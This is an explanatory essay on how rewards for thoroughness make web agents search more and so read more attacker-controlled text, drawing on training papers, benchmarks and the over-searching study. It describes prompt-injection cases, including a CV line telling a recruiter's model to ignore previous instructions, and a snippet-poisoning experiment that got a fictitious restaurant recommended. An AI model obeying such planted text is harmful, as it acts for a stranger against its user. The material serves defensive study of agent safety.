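# How rewarding thoroughness exposes web agents to untrusted content

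## How a web agent reads pages that strangers can write

A web agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and takes other actions in a loop until it finishes a task. Some look up one fact and stop, while deep research agents run many searches, sometimes dozens, and write long reports with citations. People use web agents for shopping advice, medical questions, literature surveys and office chores.

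Developers judge web agents mostly on whether their answers are right and complete. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing benchmarks for search agents mainly measure accuracy and task performance, with little attention to safety. An agent can often score better by reading more. But almost anyone can put text on the open web, and some people write false claims or commands aimed at the agent itself. When deciding how far an agent should search, it isn't obvious whether thoroughness makes it less safe, because further reading is also how an agent finds out that something it read earlier was false.

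### One question, step by step

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave five deep research systems eleven phrasings of the query "best antivirus software 2026".

The agent begins with a context, which is the text the model receives as input. At the start the context holds the user's question and the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions of the operator (the company or developer that runs the agent). The model produces a "thought", a short passage of planning, and then an "action", such as a search query. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns an "observation": search results, or the text of a page. All three go onto the end of the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. *DLLM-Searcher* (2026), a paper on building search agents, gives the loop in symbols:

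$$\mathcal{H}_0 = (S, Q), \qquad (T_n, A_n) = f_\theta(\mathcal{H}_{n-1}), \qquad \mathcal{H}_n = (\mathcal{H}_{n-1}, T_n, A_n, O_n)$$

Here $S$ is the system prompt, $Q$ the question, $f_\theta$ the model, and $T_n$, $A_n$ and $O_n$ the thought, action and observation at step $n$. The observation $O_n$, which a stranger may have written, joins the same sequence as $S$ and $Q$ and, in this basic design, stays there. *SmartSearch* (2026) also conditions each step on the entire history, so a sentence from the second search can still affect the ninth.

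For the antivirus question, the first query might be "antivirus test results 2026". The search engine returns a list of links, each with a snippet of about 25 words. The agent can answer from the snippets or open some of the pages. OpenAI's developer documentation says its web search tool can search, open a page, and find something within a page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a similar product, gives the size of an average web page as about 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). After the agent opens five such pages, its context holds about 12,500 tokens from the web and perhaps ten from the user.

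Pages also contain the addresses of other pages. Anthropic's tool fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, a rule meant to stop an agent from leaking private data in an address it makes up. But addresses in earlier search results and fetched pages count, so the author of one page can suggest which page the agent fetches next.

The agent then either searches again or stops, and designs differ in how this is decided. In the simplest mode that Microsoft offers developers, the software passes the user's question straight to the search tool and the model answers from the top results, with no option to search again. The deep research system that Dong and colleagues tested has a separate reflection step, which judges whether the material is sufficient, and a cap of three rounds with two queries each. *MTA-Agent* (2026), a recipe for agents that work with images as well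 as text, ends the loop under any of four conditions, none of which depends on who wrote the pages: the model signals that it should stop, with confidence above 0.7; two tool calls in a row fail; the context grows too long; or the agent reaches six iterations. The six-iteration cap is a search budget, the largest number of searches or steps an agent may use on a task.

Finally, the agent answers or acts. A research agent would recommend an antivirus product and cite its sources. An agent that controls a browser could also download the installer or fill in the order form. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more sources than it cites, so a user who checks every citation may still miss the page that changed the answer.

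### Whose text it is

Untrusted content is text or images that reach the agent from someone who is neither its user nor its operator. In the antivirus example, every snippet and every page is untrusted, including the honest ones. Much of this content may be user-generated, on pages that members of the public can write on, such as forum threads and wikis.

Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who controls neither the search engine nor the model, and who doesn't know how any particular user will phrase the question. The attacker finds a forum thread that keeps turning up in searches on a topic and posts a comment there, so a later search that returns the thread also returns the comment.

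That event is exposure: a search or page fetch returns a hostile or misleading page to the agent during a task. Exposure is not yet harm, since the agent may read the comment and make no use of it. Zhang and colleagues keep the two apart with a simple product. If $E$ is exposure and $M$ is the event that the final report mentions the attacker's product, then

$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \cdot \Pr[M \mid E]$$

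The equation holds because, in their experiments, no report ever mentioned the product without exposure. (They made up the product names, so an agent had nowhere else to get them.)

Many companies instead connect a language model to a fixed collection of their own manuals or policies, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. The owner knows the sources in advance, few people can edit them, and a question usually triggers a single retrieval. If a document is wrong or malicious, the owner can delete it. Dong and colleagues stress that developers have less control on the open web, where an outside search company ranks the results, the pages keep changing, and the agent's developer can't clean them up beforehand. A few documents planted in a private collection can still dictate the model's answers to chosen questions, but the attacker first has to get write access.

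OpenAI's tool lets a developer restrict searches to as many as 100 named domains, or block up to 100. A list of permitted domains determines whose websites the agent reads, but the developer can't tell from it what a given page contains today. If one of those websites hosts public comments, strangers can still write there.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

A person reading a forum thread knows that the posts are not instructions from their employer, but it is hard to make a language model treat page text the same way, as material to consider and never as orders. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into, say, a web form. Programmers can prevent this because a database engine handles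 commands and stored values differently, and a properly built query never runs a value as a command. A language model has no such separation, because all it does is predict the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Developers wrap each part of the context in tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and train models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognize each tag's effect on the models' internal activity. Then they gave the models text written in the style of a user's message but placed inside tool tags. The classifier's score for "user" would have been near zero if the models had identified the source by its tags. In three of the models it was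 between 79 and 88%, which shows that the style of the text had more influence than the tag.

Models can confuse the sources of text even without an attacker. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, asked 20 models to edit a pasted text that had a stray remark from the user on the line below. Every model sometimes returned the remark as part of the edited text, including Claude Opus 4.8 in 19% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 32%. Markers around the pasted text cut those rates to 2% and 12%, and an added instruction to leave out anything beyond the markers brought both to zero. But the error that matters for web agents is the opposite one, mistaking document text for the user's words, and this fix worked well when nobody was trying to defeat it. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) notes that harmless leftovers in retrieved material, such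 as to-do notes and formatting hints, can also steer a model.

Could better training settle the matter? *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes one attempt, which wraps every instruction and every piece of data in a labeled block and trains the model to carry out only those instructions that a separate call names. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no such training can give a guarantee. Take the model's internal representation of some piece of text, and try to guess from it alone whether the source was trusted or untrusted, when the two are equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

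$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best method is wrong 1% of the time.

Some overlap is certain at the model's input, because words like "you" and "write" occur in both commands and documents, and each enters the model as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, a word's representation also reflects its surroundings, including tags. Pant and colleagues assume rather than prove that the overlap persists there. This is a real gap, since a model would do any sorting by source in those deeper layers, but experiments by Ye and colleagues make the assumption plausible. The theorem rules out perfect prevention by the model alone. It doesn't estimate how often a model will fail in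 practice, and it doesn't apply where software outside the model decides which actions to allow.

Training has made models much harder to hijack. Anthropic reported such gains for Claude Opus 4.5 but added that no browser agent is immune.

### Hidden commands and plain falsehoods

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in untrusted content to try to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the reader to ignore previous instructions and approve him for interview. If the recruiter's model complies, it has treated the applicant's data as an instruction from the recruiter. A page containing such text is a hostile page.

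A misleading page states something false without giving the agent instructions. Zhang and colleagues added one sentence to the search snippet of a real forum thread, recommending a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin called Sol Azteca. They altered the search results before the agent received them, so nothing false went onto the live web. The agent's report called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and cited the thread. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who ran code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page, which exposed his private key and lost him about $2,500.

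The two problems need different remedies. A model that perfectly separated data from instructions would defeat the CV trick but could still send diners to Sol Azteca, because a restaurant recommendation is the sort of data the user asked for. The agent would also have to check whether the restaurant exists, which would probably take another search.

### The argument in four links

A thoroughness incentive is anything in training, evaluation or instructions that rewards an agent for finding more without penalizing the extra reading. The argument that such incentives make web agents less safe depends on four linked claims. Each could be false, and the sections below test them one at a time.

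1. Thoroughness incentives make agents search more. This fails if agents learn to stop once they have a good answer, or if cost and delay hold them back anyway.
2. More searching brings more exposure. This fails if later searches mostly return pages the agent has already seen, or pages that outsiders can't edit.
3. Exposure leads to harm. This fails if the model disregards the hidden command or the false claim, or if the agent has no power to do damage.
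4. The extra reading does not correct as much harm as it adds. This fails if later pages contradict the earlier falsehoods often enough, and the agent takes notice.

The risk is the product $\Pr[E] \cdot \Pr[M \mid E]$, so evidence on exposure alone can't determine it. Doubling $\Pr[E]$ doubles the risk only if $\Pr[M \mid E]$ stays the same. An agent with twenty antivirus reviews in its context has had more chances to encounter a fake product than an agent with three, but it also has more reviews to compare the fake against. Comparison helps far less against hidden commands, because a later review can't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending files to a stranger.

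## Finding what pushes an agent to search more

The argument against rewarding thoroughness starts from the claim that these incentives make agents search more. The claim is mostly about training, where an agent learns when to search again and when to answer. Benchmarks and product promises also matter, partly because developers train agents to meet them.

### How a reward for correct answers teaches searching

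Developers typically train a search agent in two stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to imitate recorded searches by a stronger model. Then, in reinforcement learning, the agent attempts questions, software scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on an open research agent from Alibaba, describes about the simplest scoring possible. An attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches a stored correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The agent makes several attempts at each question, and training compares each one with the group's average:

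$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Training makes an attempt's choices more likely if its advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The same advantage applies to everything the agent wrote during the attempt, so a search that found nothing useful gets as much credit as the search that found the answer.

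Suppose an agent attempts one question eight times. Four attempts stop after 5 searches, and two of those are right. The other four run 15 searches, and three of those are right. The average reward is 0.625, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.375 and each wrong one −0.625. The average advantage is −0.125 for the short attempts and +0.125 for the long ones, so training moves the agent toward searching more.

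If each search subtracts 0.03 from the reward, the short attempts earn an average reward of 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 and the long ones 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. Training then moves the agent toward short attempts, even though the long ones are still right more often.

In general, if one more search raises the chance of a correct answer by $\Delta p$ and each search costs $c$, the search changes the expected reward by

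$$\Delta R = \Delta p - c$$

A search that adds 2 percentage points of accuracy is worth +0.02 when there is no penalty for searching and −0.01 when each search carries a penalty of 0.03. The penalty is the smallest accuracy gain for which the developer wants another search. A reward of 0 or 1 sets that penalty at zero, regardless of the money, delay or risk a search involves.

A small gain in accuracy reinforces extra searching only weakly, though. If the agent is right about half the time, it takes roughly 5,000 attempts with the extra search and 5,000 without it to distinguish a 2-point difference in accuracy from chance (at two standard errors). A search that has no effect on accuracy is, on average, neither reinforced nor discouraged. Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* that a reward based only on the final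 answer guides individual search decisions poorly. Agents trained this way accumulate pages when the evidence is weak, but they also sometimes stop when another search would still help.

### What happened to the call counts

Most training papers count tool calls, which include searches, page fetches and often other actions, such as running a short program. In *VGR-Searcher*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that works with both images and text, and rewarded it only for correct answers. During reinforcement learning, its average number of tool calls rose 22%, from 143.4 to 174.7. Its accuracy across ten benchmarks rose from 66.2% to 68.9%.

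MiroMind, a company that builds open research agents, saw the same pattern a year earlier. *MiroThinker* (2025) describes an agent that can make up to 600 tool calls on a task, while previous open agents were limited to fewer than 100. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and penalized badly formatted ones. Afterward, the mid-sized version made substantially more calls than it had after fine-tuning alone, and its accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher on average. MiroMind also found that some of the additional calls were redundant or contributed little, as one would expect when the reward doesn't penalize useless calls.

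Other agents came to search less. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), MiroMind kept a reward of the same form, yet the small version of the new agent took about 43% fewer rounds than its same-sized predecessor and performed 16.7% better. MiroMind credits an added training stage that taught the model to plan, reason and summarize better at each step. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a medical search agent tested on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. After reinforcement learning, the agent needed 24.01 rounds of calls instead of 28.09 for a correct answer on one version, and 37.12 instead of 40.03 on the other, while its accuracy rose by about 2 points on each.

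These falls don't contradict the arithmetic. A reward that doesn't penalize searching favors another search only while that search raises accuracy, and an agent that writes better queries runs out of useful searches sooner. But the falls do show that an agent's reward alone isn't enough to predict how many pages it will open. The learning algorithm matters too. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared several algorithms with a search limit of 32 turns. Two produced agents that searched about 8 times per question, and two others produced agents that searched about 4 times.

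The average can also fall because training has gone wrong. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports the average number of searches for several trained agents. ReSeek often made more than 20, while AutoRefine never averaged more than 0.9. AutoRefine's average was low because its training had collapsed and it had almost stopped searching, not because it was efficient.

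A high call count is also not evidence that searching works. In *Long-MDR* (2026), wrong attempts used more calls on average than right ones at every point plotted during training. This is most likely because hard questions cause both long searches and wrong answers, so comparing long attempts with short ones provides little evidence of what one more search would do.

### Room to keep going

An agent trained with no penalty for searching still has a limited context, and it can lose the whole reward if it runs out. Alibaba's team tested this by training three versions of its agent with the same reward of 0 or 1 but different context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens. During training, the average response grew at the largest limit, stayed level at the middle one and shrank at the smallest. The team's explanation is that the questions were chosen to suit the largest limit, so long attempts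 at the smallest limit ran out of context and earned nothing. The experiment measured response length rather than the number of searches, but it shows that a tight context limit can have some of the same effect as a penalty for searching.

Developers have been relaxing the limits on how long agents can search. Guo and colleagues found that their agent often filled its 128,000 tokens with searching and had no room left to answer, so they doubled the limit and reserved the last 10,000 tokens for the answer. *Long-MDR* raised its limit during training from 25 turns to 50 and then 75, and each increase at first led to longer attempts and more tool use. To keep training stable, Alibaba's team excluded some failures, including attempts that ran past the length limit without answering. As a result, the agent didn't learn from those attempts to stop sooner.

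*Kimi-Researcher* (2025) compares two versions of an agent from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. The version trained to discard unneeded documents from its context took 30% more steps than the one without this ability, and performed better. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents trained on longer interactions came to act for longer while writing less reasoning at each step.

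The choice of training questions also pushes the agent to search more. The agent learns nothing from a question it always gets right, because every attempt gets the average score and so has an advantage of zero. Alibaba's software therefore keeps replacing mastered questions with harder ones. Guo and colleagues likewise keep only questions that the agent answers correctly in one, two or three of four trial attempts. If harder questions need more steps, an improving agent will keep getting questions that reward longer searches.

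### Paying the agent to search

Some developers have set the price of a search below zero. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, add a bonus for tool calls to the reward for accuracy:

$$R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N,\; 0.15) \times R_{\text{acc}}$$

$N$ is the number of calls, and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the accuracy reward, which is 0.9 for a fully correct answer. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls. It is zero if the answer earns no credit, because Nong and colleagues expected an unconditional bonus to encourage pointless calls. They wanted some bonus because a query's wording can cause a search engine to miss the right page, which an agent may still find by rephrasing the query.

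The bonus for a correct answer is small, at 0.0225 after 5 calls and 0.135 after 30, but the training method divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose all sixteen attempts at a question are fully correct, and eight use 10 calls while eight use 20. With no other penalties, the rewards are 0.945 and 0.99, and the standard deviation is 0.0225. The advantages are −1 and +1, exactly as large as if half the attempts had been wrong. So once the agent answers a question correctly on every attempt, the bonus alone determines the advantages, and training pushes the agent to make more calls.

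The resulting agent scored 59.8% on one search benchmark, compared with 51.1% for the model it started from. Nong and colleagues had also enlarged the context and changed how the agent manages it, so this gain doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

### What benchmarks and products reward

Developers choose such rewards because they want to do well on benchmarks, and the best-known search benchmarks reward persistence. Graders mark BrowseComp's 1,266 questions on the final answer alone. Alibaba's report gives a similar training question. It describes an unnamed military officer who was also a governor, a commemorative coin, a war and the renaming of a regiment, then asks which other regiment that one was exchanged for in the 1930s. No single search is likely to find the answer, and an agent that gives up halfway gets no credit.

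Such benchmarks shape the training data. Guo and colleagues used one model to compare how much work different sets of questions require. It averaged 20.7 and 25.3 calls per question on two existing training sets, 70.6 and 85.5 on two benchmarks, and 56.8 on their own questions. Training on their questions instead of the better of two existing sets of equal size raised accuracy on the 85.5-call benchmark from 41% to 50%. This gives anyone competing on that benchmark a strong reason to train agents on long searches.

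Developers can also raise accuracy after training by using more computing. Alibaba's "Heavy Mode" runs several copies of the agent on the same question and combines their reports, which raised the BrowseComp score from 43.4% to 58.3%. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* describes an agent that combines answers from 16 parallel attempts. With that and a tool for summarizing pages, its score on the general assistant benchmark GAIA rose from 58.1 to 71.8. MiroMind's strongest system went from 85.9% to 88.2% on BrowseComp when it used four times as much computing. The amount of computing doesn't measure the number of pages read, and parallel copies may open many of the same pages. But on a leaderboard that ranks systems by accuracy, all of these increases count in full, with no deduction for the extra computing or any additional pages read.

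Agents search longest when they have a high turn limit and can start over. On BrowseComp, MiroMind allowed 300 turns per attempt and up to five restarts if the agent had no answer. MiroThinker-1.7 averaged 1,185 steps, including retries, on 295 questions it often failed, and got 32.1% right. Adding a component that checks each step during the search cut the average to 211 steps and raised accuracy to 58.5%, although MiroMind was not trying to reduce steps. At least on these questions, most of the extra steps had been wasted.

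Other benchmarks reward breadth. DeepSearchQA and WideSearch require complete lists, so an agent that stops early loses marks for the items it missed. Benchmarks for long reports often give marks for coverage. MiroMind tested its agents on 50 report-writing tasks using DeepResearchEval, which counts coverage towards report quality and scores factual accuracy separately. A rival system, Kimi-K2.5, scored 76.0 for report quality, close to the best score of 76.8, but only 64.1 for factuality, where the best score was 85.5. A developer who looked only at report quality would miss the gap in factuality.

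Instructions can also make an agent search more, without any training. The system prompt for Alibaba's agent instructs it to "conduct thorough, multi-source investigations into any topic", to draw on diverse sources for every request, and to use credible sources. But the prompt doesn't distinguish a request for a phone number from a literature survey, and it leaves the agent to judge when it has enough information.

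Companies also advertise breadth. In its *Kimi Deep Research Overview*, Moonshot AI tells customers that the agent plans an average of 74 keywords per task and finds 206 web addresses. This is better evidence of what Moonshot AI thinks will sell than of what users prefer. The agent may also read far fewer pages than it finds. The company says it selects the top 3.2% of the content, which would be about seven pages if the percentage refers to pages.

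### What happens when searches cost something

If agents search more because extra calls carry no penalty, adding a penalty should reduce the number of calls. The best evidence that this can work without hurting accuracy comes from agents that already make few calls. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) trained an agent with rewards tied to whether its calls supplied necessary evidence. On search benchmarks, it averaged 1.89 calls and scored 60.55, while another agent with the same tools averaged 2.54 calls and scored 58.12. The agents' training differed, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The reduction was also less than one call per question, which is little evidence that an agent could make fifty fewer calls on a long question.

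*SearchArt* (2026) studies longer searches, using training questions that took between 20 and 149 turns. Its reward favored attempts of an efficient length. The number of calls dropped sharply early in training and then leveled off, while the reward kept rising.

Moonshot AI uses a gentler method. In a correct attempt with $T$ steps, step $i$ earns

$$r_i = r\,\gamma^{\,T-i}$$

where $r$ is the reward for the final answer and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.98, the opening step of a correct 10-step attempt would earn 0.83 and that of a correct 23-step attempt 0.64. A wrong attempt gets no such reward, however short it was. The discount therefore favors the shorter of two correct searches, but an agent that is about to give a wrong answer still gains by searching on if that would put it right. With this discount in its training, Kimi-Researcher still averaged 23 steps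 and more than 200 web addresses per task. A mild preference for brevity doesn't make a brief agent.

Agents can learn to search more even when training penalizes some searches. *VideoSearcher* (2026) penalized excessive and duplicate searches but rewarded tool use in attempts that ended with a correct answer, and useful searching still increased. Xiong and colleagues penalized the agent for misusing the search tool and for ignoring a controller that told it during training when to stop or continue. The number of searches still rose as the agent trained, partly because the controller also kept it from stopping too soon. Removing the penalties lowered average accuracy from 41.1% to 36.2%.

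I don't expect any of these penalties to reduce exposure in proportion to the calls they prevent, because they treat a government website and an anonymous forum the same. Penalties for duplicates may improve safety the least, since a repeated search mostly returns pages the agent has already seen.

### From more calls to more exposure

So incentives do affect how much agents search, but only under some conditions. Agents trained on correctness alone have learned to make more calls when they had room for them and the questions were hard enough to need them. Better planning has reduced calls under the same kind of reward, and some developers have reduced them by rewarding agents for making fewer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that rewards for the final outcome encourage longer reasoning.

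The link between more calls and more exposure to attack is an inference, and call counts are a poor measure of that exposure. On the benchmark where Guo and colleagues counted 85.5 calls, about 36 were searches and 19 were page reads. Most of the rest handled images, including nearly 10 that only zoomed in on a picture the agent already had. MiroThinker's calls include running its own programs, which doesn't necessarily bring in text from strangers.

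The training environment can also differ from the web that agents will search for users. Xiong and colleagues trained and tested on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and Alibaba's team ran many of its early experiments on a 2024 copy. Members of the public write Wikipedia, but nobody can add new text to a frozen copy. An agent could learn to run long searches there, where they are harmless, and keep doing so on the open web.

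Even a page that the agent opens may not reach its main model intact. MiroThinker passes each page to a smaller model, which extracts what seems relevant to the task. A hidden command would have to influence the smaller model or survive its summary. MiroThinker also keeps only the five most recent tool results in its context, so a hostile page drops out after five more results. But it keeps all of its own reasoning, including any false claim it copied from the page.

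However, counting only opened pages would miss some exposure. If Kimi's agent reads the pages at seven of 206 addresses, it may still see titles or snippets from the other 199. Zhang and colleagues got a fictitious restaurant recommended with just one sentence in a snippet.

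## Measuring what each extra search buys

Each extra search brings more untrusted text into the agent's context, so it should improve the answer enough to justify the risk. A developer can check whether it does by running the agent with different search limits and plotting its accuracy at each one.

### Drawing the curve

An evaluator can measure the benefit of extra searches by running an agent on the same set of questions at several budgets, such as 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 searches. The model, search engine, instructions and grading stay fixed. On a plot of the share of correct answers against the search budget, the rise from one point to the next is the accuracy gained from the larger budget. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests agents in a similar way, increasing the token budget from low to high and reporting a curve instead of a single score.

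An agent may not use its whole budget. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro budgets of 10, 30 and 100 calls to each of its tools on BrowseComp. It scored 10.3%, 10.5% and 12.6%, but made only 7.9, 13.8 and 14.2 searches on average. The small gain in score is therefore little evidence about the value of a fiftieth search, because the agent rarely made that many. When the agent could also see its remaining budget, its accuracy at a budget of 10 rose to 12.8%.

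To find out whether a larger search budget helps, researchers have to raise it. Plotting accuracy against the number of searches each run happened to use is no substitute, because hard questions lead to both long searches and wrong answers. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), runs with more than 40 tool calls were right only 17.5% of the time. On *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of browsing questions set in Korean contexts, GPT-5.5 had a budget of 10 and averaged 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong. Doubling the budget lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised another's by 4.

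### Reading off where it flattens

A curve can look flat because the test is too small to detect a gain. In *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026), a standard search agent scored between 31% and 39% at every budget from 10 to 50 decisions. The test used 128 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of a few points.

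*AgentIdeaBench* (2026), which tests agents on proposing scientific hypotheses, uses a more sensitive method. It runs the same items at every budget, calculates the change for each item, and resamples the items 10,000 times to check whether the average change could be due to chance. None of the five models' performance changed detectably between 5 and 10 calls. One model improved with a budget above 10, although the average across all five barely changed, so a developer should plot performance against budget for the model they intend to use.

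Counting the runs that the budget cut short also helps. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions from a network of linked facts. Its accuracy rose sharply between budgets of 10 and 30 calls and then leveled off. On the larger question set, a budget of 10 cut short 118 of 258 runs, while a budget of 30 cut short only 11. With the budget of 30, the agent averaged about 13 turns, but budgets below 20 often ended a search too soon, so a budget set at that average would have been too low.

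Some curves keep rising, only more slowly. *From Search to Research* (2026), a paper on agents that look for investment signals, suggests a formula for such curves:

$$Q(b) = Q_\infty - A\,(b+b_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $Q(b)$ is the score at budget $b$, $Q_\infty$ is the score the curve approaches, and the developer fits $A$, $b_0$ and $\alpha$ to the measured points. Suppose $Q_\infty = 0.9$, $A = 0.6$ and $b_0 = \alpha = 1$. Accuracy is then 60% after one search, 80% after five and 87.7% after 25. The seventh search adds 1.07 percentage points and the eighth adds 0.83, so a developer who wants at least one point from each search should stop at seven, while one who would accept a tenth of a point should allow 24.

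### What the over-searching study found

Over-searching means continuing to search after it has stopped improving the answer. Xie and colleagues built the OverSearchQA benchmark to measure it. They give its size as 1,188 questions, although their counts by category add up to 1,158. Half of the questions have no answer. Some ask about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise (how many eggs do tigers lay?) or leave out something essential, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. The other half can be answered and are similar in wording and length.

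An agent is correct on an unanswerable question if it abstains, for instance by saying that it doesn't know or by asking for clarification. Let $A(q,S)$ be 1 if the agent responds correctly to question $q$ after the sequence of searches $S$, and 0 otherwise. Over a set of questions $\mathcal{D}$, overall correctness is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{D}} A(q,S)$$

Xie and colleagues define an agent as over-searching when gains in this average shrink towards zero as it keeps searching. They measure this over many questions because in a single run the agent may be right by luck, or switch between right and wrong answers as it reads.

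The researchers then varied the maximum number of searches that o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, could make per question from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions improved most with the first search and leveled off at about seven. The share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined to answer fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, so it wrongly answered about 35 more of the nearly 600.

| Searches allowed | Overall accuracy | Tokens per correct answer |
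|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

Overall accuracy stopped rising at three searches. Accuracy on answerable questions kept rising well past that point, but more wrong answers to unanswerable questions canceled the gains. With fewer unanswerable questions in the test, the best budget would have been closer to seven searches. Xie and colleagues took their questions from existing benchmarks, so the even split between answerable and unanswerable questions isn't an estimate of what real users ask.

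The retrieved documents help explain why abstention fell. When every document for an unanswerable question indicated that it had no answer, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. When every document seemed to support an answer, they abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. But at most 22% of the documents retrieved for these questions indicated that there was no answer, since people rarely write pages about what nobody knows. Searching again therefore mostly adds apparent support for an answer that doesn't exist.

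### Tokens per correct answer

The last column of the table is Xie and colleagues' measure of cost, tokens per correct answer (TPC):

$$\mathrm{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,|S_q|\right)}{\sum_q \mathrm{Correct}(q)}$$

For each question, $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x_q$ is the number it reads, and $|S_q|$ is the number of searches it runs. The weights express the prices of reading a token and running a search relative to the price of writing a token. A correct abstention counts as a correct answer.

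Suppose an agent gets 6 of 10 questions right. On each question it writes 400 tokens, reads 4,000 and searches twice, for a weighted total of 400 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,400 tokens. The TPC is 24,000 / 6 = 4,000. With a larger budget, it writes 600 tokens, reads 10,000 and searches five times per question, and gets 7 right. The weighted total per question is now 5,600 and the TPC is 56,000 / 7 = 8,000. But the developer is deciding whether one more correct answer is worth an extra 32,000 tokens. It could be well worth it in a medical diagnosis and a waste in casual conversation, which is why Xie and colleagues don't set a universal threshold for over-searching.

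The weight of 500 per search looks far too low. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million written tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. With that weight, the two TPCs in the example become roughly 30,000 and 64,000. The published values are also hard to compare across experiments. For o4-mini, TPC is about 1,020 in the main comparison, which allowed 10 searches, but 7,490 in the series above when the limit was nine. The trend within each experiment is more useful than the absolute numbers.

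Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high also increased TPC from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, while correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. These accuracy differences are small enough to be chance, unlike the near tripling of TPC.

OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini had a TPC of 38,900, about 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search and 38 times that of ordinary o4-mini with search. It answered more of the answerable questions than either of them but correctly abstained less often. The systems differ in more than the number of searches, so the ratios don't isolate the effect of searching on TPC. But they show how high a deep research agent's TPC is on short factual questions, many of which an ordinary model can answer from memory.

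### How many of the searches were unnecessary

Xie and colleagues also estimated how many searches the models could have skipped. For each question a model got right, they progressively shortened its sequence of searches and made it answer from what remained. They counted the smallest number of searches that still gave a correct answer as the number needed. Across six models, the average was 0.620 searches made and 0.364 needed, an excess of about 70.5%.

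The 70.5% of searches that were unnecessary amount to 0.256 of a search per question, or about one for every four questions. *SAAS* (2026), a paper on training agents to search less, distinguishes searches on questions the model could answer from memory from redundant searches later in a run. Because the averages are below one search per question, the 70.5% probably consists largely of searches on questions that needed none. The figure doesn't show whether the fortieth search of a deep research agent is useful.

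The estimate also relies on hindsight. If an agent guesses correctly and then searches to check, the estimate counts that search as unnecessary, even though the agent had no way of knowing the guess was right. The calculation leaves out questions the model got wrong, so it misses both the searches wasted on them and any further searches that might have led to the right answer.

### Questions that reward long searches

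On BrowseComp, recent models gain a great deal from searching longer. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, tested several with limits of 1, 5 and 25 turns. A turn is a round of one or more searches. Patel, in *Live Web Search Benchmarks*, gives these results with Perplexity's search engine:

| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns | Cost per question, 1 to 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
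| Claude Opus 5 | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% | $0.14 to $0.99 |
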